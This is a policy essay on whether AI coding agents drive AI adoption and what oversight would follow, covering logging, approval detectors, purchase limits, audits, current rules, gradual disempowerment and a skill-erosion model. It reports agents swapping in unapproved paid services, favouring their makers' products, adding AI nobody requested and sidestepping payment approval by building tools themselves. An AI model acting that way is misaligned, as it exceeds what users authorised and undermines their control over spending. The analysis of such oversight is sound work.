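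For software, a few companies could supply most of the records of agents' activity. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) found that Claude, Codex, Cursor and Copilot accounted for more than 80% of coding-agent adoption. Linking such records to outcomes is feasible, since *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* combined the GitHub histories of more than 100,000 developers with data on their AI use. In that study, successive AI tools cumulatively increased code commits by 180% but the number of projects by only 50%, so counting commits would greatly exaggerate growth in the number of potential adopters.

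Outsiders can already do part of this work by running the same requests on old and new models, as Amplifying does, and then looking in public code for any defaults that changed. Amplifying has counted 225.8 million public commits and pull requests with an agent's mark, 83% of them from Claude Code. But the unit counted differs between agents, so researchers should follow each agent over time instead of comparing totals.

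Only the companies that run agents can randomly change the recommendations that real users receive. These companies also sell AI, so they have a commercial interest in the result. Murphy-Hill and colleagues disclose a similar conflict. They work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells the tool they studied. An outside team could reduce the problem by registering its analysis plan before the experiment and receiving the linked records with names and private text removed.

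## What a positive finding would mean for oversight of deployment decisions

If an outside team ran such an experiment and found that agents drive a large share of AI adoption, people who accepted the result could still disagree about whether anything was wrong. They might see it as poor control of spending, unfair competition, an early stage of people losing control of the economy, or just a new way of selling software.

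### Poor purchasing controls

A finance manager could take the finding to mean that the firm's purchasing rules no longer work. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar problem from their own experience, in which Gemini replaced the free Dragonfly tool with a paid Google service that their institutions had not agreed to pay for. They warn that such replacements can raise a project's costs and break company policy, for example by bringing in a competitor's service. In their user study, 60% of participants were concerned that this kind of bias could undermine their autonomy in making decisions.

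On this view, a paid mapping service that nobody approved would be just as much of a problem as an unapproved AI product. The firm can extend its existing rules to agents, and governments have no particular reason to get involved. But purchasing rules protect only the firm's own interests. If every firm willingly approves what its agents suggest, agents could change what the whole economy uses without any of these rules failing.

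### Unfair competition

An agent has a conflict of interest when its maker also sells one of the products it can choose. Zhang and colleagues warn that AI companies could deliberately steer recommendations towards a sponsor's services, which would hold back competitors and help create digital monopolies. They note that governments already have laws against biased and misleading digital recommendations.

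The median Gini index, which measures how concentrated models' choices of provider were, was 0.80. The index is 0 when a model uses every provider equally often and approaches 1 when it always uses the same one out of many. With ten providers, a model would score 0.80 if it used one of them 90% of the time and divided the rest evenly among the other nine.

Some of this concentration may come from models favouring their makers' services, as several did in the tests by Catal and colleagues. But DeepSeek's model used Google's services in 98.6% of its speech-recognition programs, although DeepSeek competes with Google. Smaller providers would lose customers whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on it. A competition authority can order a company to stop favouring its own products, but if every model has learned the same preference from public code, no company may be at fault.

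### Gradual loss of human control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy without any AI system trying to seize power. Markets and governments serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human workers to function. Both kinds of influence weaken as AI does more of the work and makes more of the choices. Kulveit and colleagues mention choosing suppliers and recommending products among the decisions that firms and consumers may hand over to AI. They expect competition to speed this up, because a firm that insists on strict human oversight will fall behind rivals that don't.

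People who hold this view have a particular reason to worry about agents that spread AI, because an agent that persuades a firm to use AI for purchasing also influences who will make the firm's next purchases.

But a positive finding would support only one step of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues also expect human labour to lose much of its economic role and failing institutions to weaken each other instead of acting as checks. Adoption data can't show either of these. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of their scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

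Kulveit and colleagues also propose tracking different measures, namely the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision. Adding a language model to a million search boxes would hardly change the first figure.

### An ordinary sales channel

Firms have long learned about products from the people selling them. In the tetracycline study, most doctors who adopted the drug first heard of it from a sales representative, and the drug was useful. The idea that AI agents are just another sales channel fits a broader case against special rules for AI, though nobody prominent appears to have argued it in detail.

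*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that President Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI and praised AI companies' "tremendous self-policing". The vice president also prefers working with these companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU's AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that this year's amendments mostly bought time.

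Applied to agents, the argument would be that a shop owner who gets bad advice can cancel the subscription, that a vendor who lies is already breaking the law, and that a special rule for AI products would protect their competitors at the customers' expense.

This comparison works best when buyers can recognise a sales pitch. Doctors knew that Lederle's representatives worked for Lederle, but most participants in Zhang and colleagues' study didn't notice that a model had changed the service in their code.

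Some critics reject self-policing altogether. Rugaber and colleagues quote Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, who says that reducing AI's harms requires legal liability, regulation and an end to the race that drives unsafe decisions. But Pascal was talking about the most advanced AI in general, and a biased recommendation for transcription software is a much smaller harm.

### What each kind of evidence would justify

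These views lead to different policies, but some responses make sense only if the evidence is strong enough:

| Finding | What it would show | What it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Agents initiate most adoptions | Agents handle many sign-ups and installations, perhaps on people's orders | Records of who chose and who approved; spending limits |
| Agents drive many adoptions | Many people would not have adopted, or not then, without an agent | Disclosure of conflicts of interest; approval for AI that nobody requested; a competition inquiry if one maker gains |
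| Adoption sustains itself through agents | Growth would continue without advertising or other outside causes | Approval rules across many firms; power to pause a default that is spreading |

Agents create 80% of new databases at Neon. If customers asked for all of them, an approval rule would only delay what they wanted. High counts do justify better records, because without records nobody can tell whether customers asked for the databases. High counts also justify spending limits, which protect against ordinary mistakes as well as bias.

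Even with proof that agents drive adoption, regulators would need to know what happened after each adoption to judge whether it did harm. Suppose agents' suggestions lead 1,000 firms to start using an AI transcription service. If 900 of them are still paying a year later and saving money, restricting the suggestions would probably hurt firms more than it helped them. If 600 have cancelled and another 200 don't know they have the service, the case for a restriction is much stronger.

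If growth were self-sustaining, ending a discount or an advertising campaign would no longer stop it. Stopping it would require reducing the number of adoptions that each adoption triggers, though a small reduction might be enough. In the earlier Hawkes example, each generation of adoptions was 1.02 times as large as the one before. If human reviewers rejected one in ten of the adoptions that agents choose, each human event would trigger 0.27 agent events instead of 0.3, and each agent event would trigger 0.81 instead of 0.9. The growth factor would fall to 0.93, so growth would die out unless outside causes kept restarting it.

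In this example, rejecting 2% would bring the factor slightly below 1. But if the factor were 1.5 and agents accounted for all of it, reviewers would have to reject more than a third to do the same. Regulators would therefore need an estimate of the factor, not just evidence that it was above 1.

### Oversight measures and their costs

Logging is probably the cheapest measure, because agent makers and platforms already store much of the data that would go into a provenance record. The main risk is to privacy, since a request to an agent can reveal a firm's plans, and a full log may contain its customers' messages. A firm could store only a category, such as "the request did not mention AI", and delete the original text after a few months, but auditors would then have to trust whoever assigned the categories.

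Logging can also encourage people to hide agents' work. If a firm required a second reviewer for every commit with an agent's mark, some developers in a hurry would turn the marks off. Agents' recorded share of the work would then fall even if their actual share was growing. Kulveit and colleagues expect this with restrictions on AI generally, since the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. A better rule would apply to anyone who adds a new AI service, whether they used an agent or wrote the code by hand, so developers would gain nothing by hiding the agent.

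Such a rule needs a named person to give approval. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would name the reviewer and state what they can decide, when they should step in, and where they should send problems they can't resolve. For the search box, the reviewer should also see the monthly cost and a version without AI.

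Approval is of little use if reviewers accept everything. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who had already handled 50 or more requests refused only about 5% of dangerous commands. Requests for approval should therefore be rare, which is difficult if the system produces many false alarms. Suppose agents make 10,000 changes to a company's software and add AI that nobody requested in 50 of them. The company could choose between two detectors:

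| What the detector flags | Real cases caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any code that looks related to AI | 45 of 50 | 199 | 18% |
| The first connection to a new AI provider | 40 of 50 | 10 | 80% |

Reviewers using the first detector would soon learn that most of its alarms are false. The second detector is better, even though it catches fewer cases, because reviewers would have a reason to look at each alarm. It would miss an agent that increases use of a provider the company already pays.

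Disclosing a conflict of interest is easy. When Claude Code suggests Bun, for example, it could mention that Anthropic owns it. Disclosure would help against self-preference, but not against the pro-AI bias that models from every company seem to share. Telling a model to be fair is not a reliable substitute. Zhang and colleagues found that such prompts reduced the number of services that models replaced without being asked, but did not eliminate the bias.

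Purchase limits are easy to enforce, because a payment company can block any transaction that breaks them. Since Stripe's default limit applies to each provider separately, a firm would also need a total limit, or a rule that a person must approve the first payment to any new AI provider. These restrictions reduce how much agents can do without help.

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's role in markets to be mostly stopgaps, because firms and countries without such limits would have an economic advantage. An agent can also avoid a purchase by writing the software itself. If it builds a search tool that sends queries through the firm's existing account with a model maker, no new payment needs approval.

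Periodic audits could catch some of these cases. If 1% of a firm's adoptions are unauthorised, an auditor who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. But tracing 300 adoptions back to a request and an approval takes a lot of skilled work, and may be impossible without logs. Auditors can also have conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), who heads a company that sells AI assurance, asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" in *Schellman CEO*.

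### What current rules require

None of the main current instruments appears to require a record of who or what initiated a deployment.

The EU's AI Act requires the most record-keeping. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, organisations that use high-risk AI systems must provide competent human oversight, monitor the systems, and keep logs for at least six months. Employers must notify affected workers and their representatives, and public authorities must register the systems they use.

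These duties concern how an organisation uses a system, not how it came to adopt it. The article, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires organisations to assign oversight to "natural persons who have the necessary competence", who watch over the system once it is running. If an AI system screens job applicants, its logs might show which applications it rejected in March, but not that an AI agent had recommended the system in January.

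The duties don't apply yet. EU legislators postponed them this year, partly because technical standards were late. Under the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, they will apply to most high-risk uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. An ordinary website's search box or a transcription service for weekly meetings would probably not count as high-risk even then.

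AGORA's short summary, *2025 AI Action Plan*, lists revised US federal procurement guidelines among the plan's measures. It doesn't mention a record of who or what proposed a purchase, though the guidelines themselves may require one. An authorised contracting officer normally has to sign a federal contract, and the signature shows who approved the purchase. But the officer might not know that an AI agent drew up the shortlist, or that a contractor's coding agent added a language model to the finished software.

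The White House accord of 29 September 2026 applies to companies that develop AI, not to their customers, and creates no new legal requirements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee.

The text quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for the controls to cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and prevent models from hacking. An agent that subscribes to an AI scheduling assistant with its user's card is not hacking or acting in any of those areas.

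The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they have agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

These auditors could also test whether a company's agent favours the company's own products, if the company agreed to widen the audit. But that would leave out Amazon, which did not sign, even though its model was among those that favoured their makers' services in Catal and colleagues' tests.

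### Acting before the data are clear

Good evidence about what agents cause could take years to collect, and by then people may find it harder to stop using AI. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how this could happen.

Each person in the model does a task either alone or with AI. Work done alone is worth the person's skill, which lies between 0 and 1. Work done with AI is worth b, regardless of skill. Practice raises a person's skill towards 1, and relying on AI lets it fall towards 0. From time to time, people compare their results with those of a randomly chosen person, and they are more likely to copy someone who is doing better. In the simplest version, the share of people who use AI, x, changes as follows:

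dx/dt = λβx(1 − x)(b − m)

Here m is the average skill of those who still work alone, λ is how often people reconsider, and β is how strongly they respond to differences in results. People copy each other, as in the Bass model, but they can also stop using AI.

If everyone is an expert, m is 1, so AI spreads only when b is above 1. Once everyone relies on AI, returning to working alone is harder because the first people to stop have lost their skills. They do badly at first and may go back to AI before anyone copies them. With Lambiotte's standard settings, the population returns to working alone only if b is below 0.32.

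When b is between 0.32 and 1, a population of experts keeps working without AI, while a population that relies on AI keeps using it. At b = 0.6, a population in which everyone uses AI produces work worth 0.6, but could produce work worth 1 if people still had their skills.

A temporary advantage can therefore have a lasting effect. In simulations with a little random switching, Lambiotte raised b from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, and later lowered it again. When the increase lasted 15 time units, every population went back to working mostly without AI. At 16 units, 30% of the populations kept using it, and at 17 all of them did. If people reconsider about once a week, this tipping point comes after about four months. It comes sooner when skills fade faster:

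| Weeks for an unused skill to lose 63% of its value | Weeks of temporary advantage before half the populations keep using AI |
|---|---|
| 20 | 37 |
| 10 | 21 |
| 5 | 16 |
| 2.5 | 13 |
| 1.25 | 11 |

Whether people can return to working without AI depends on how quickly they relearn skills. Doubling that speed raises the threshold for return from 0.32 to 0.49, whereas the speed at which skills fade does not affect the threshold. Lambiotte therefore suggests training for people who go back. In one set of simulations, skill among people who worked without AI helped a population return about three times as much as the same amount of skill among AI users.

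Lambiotte did not fit the model to data, so the four months are not a forecast. If people reconsidered every three months and their skills changed correspondingly slowly, the tipping point would come after four years. The model also assumes that AI helps novices and experts produce equally good work, and it includes no AI agents that promote AI.

Some adoptions are easier to reverse than others. A developer who lets an agent write all the code may lose the ability to write it alone, but a website owner whose search box calls a language model loses no skill and can later replace the model with keyword search.

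Still, the model is a reason to think that waiting for better data is risky. A firm that waits two years for a conclusive experiment may find that few of its staff can still do the work without AI. This doesn't justify restricting agents in particular, because skills fade in the same way whether an agent, a manager or a low price led people to adopt AI. Firms could have staff do some of their work without AI, though that work would be slower. They should also start logging who chooses each product early on, because they may not be able to reconstruct this later.

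More burdensome measures, such as approval rules for a whole industry, can usually wait for evidence that agents drive adoption. The case for acting sooner is strongest where skills take a long time to relearn and mistakes are serious. Lambiotte cites reports that experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine patients with an internal camera, lost skill after routinely using AI. A hospital could reasonably require a named doctor's approval before adding an AI system for this work, even if nobody yet knows how often agents recommend one.
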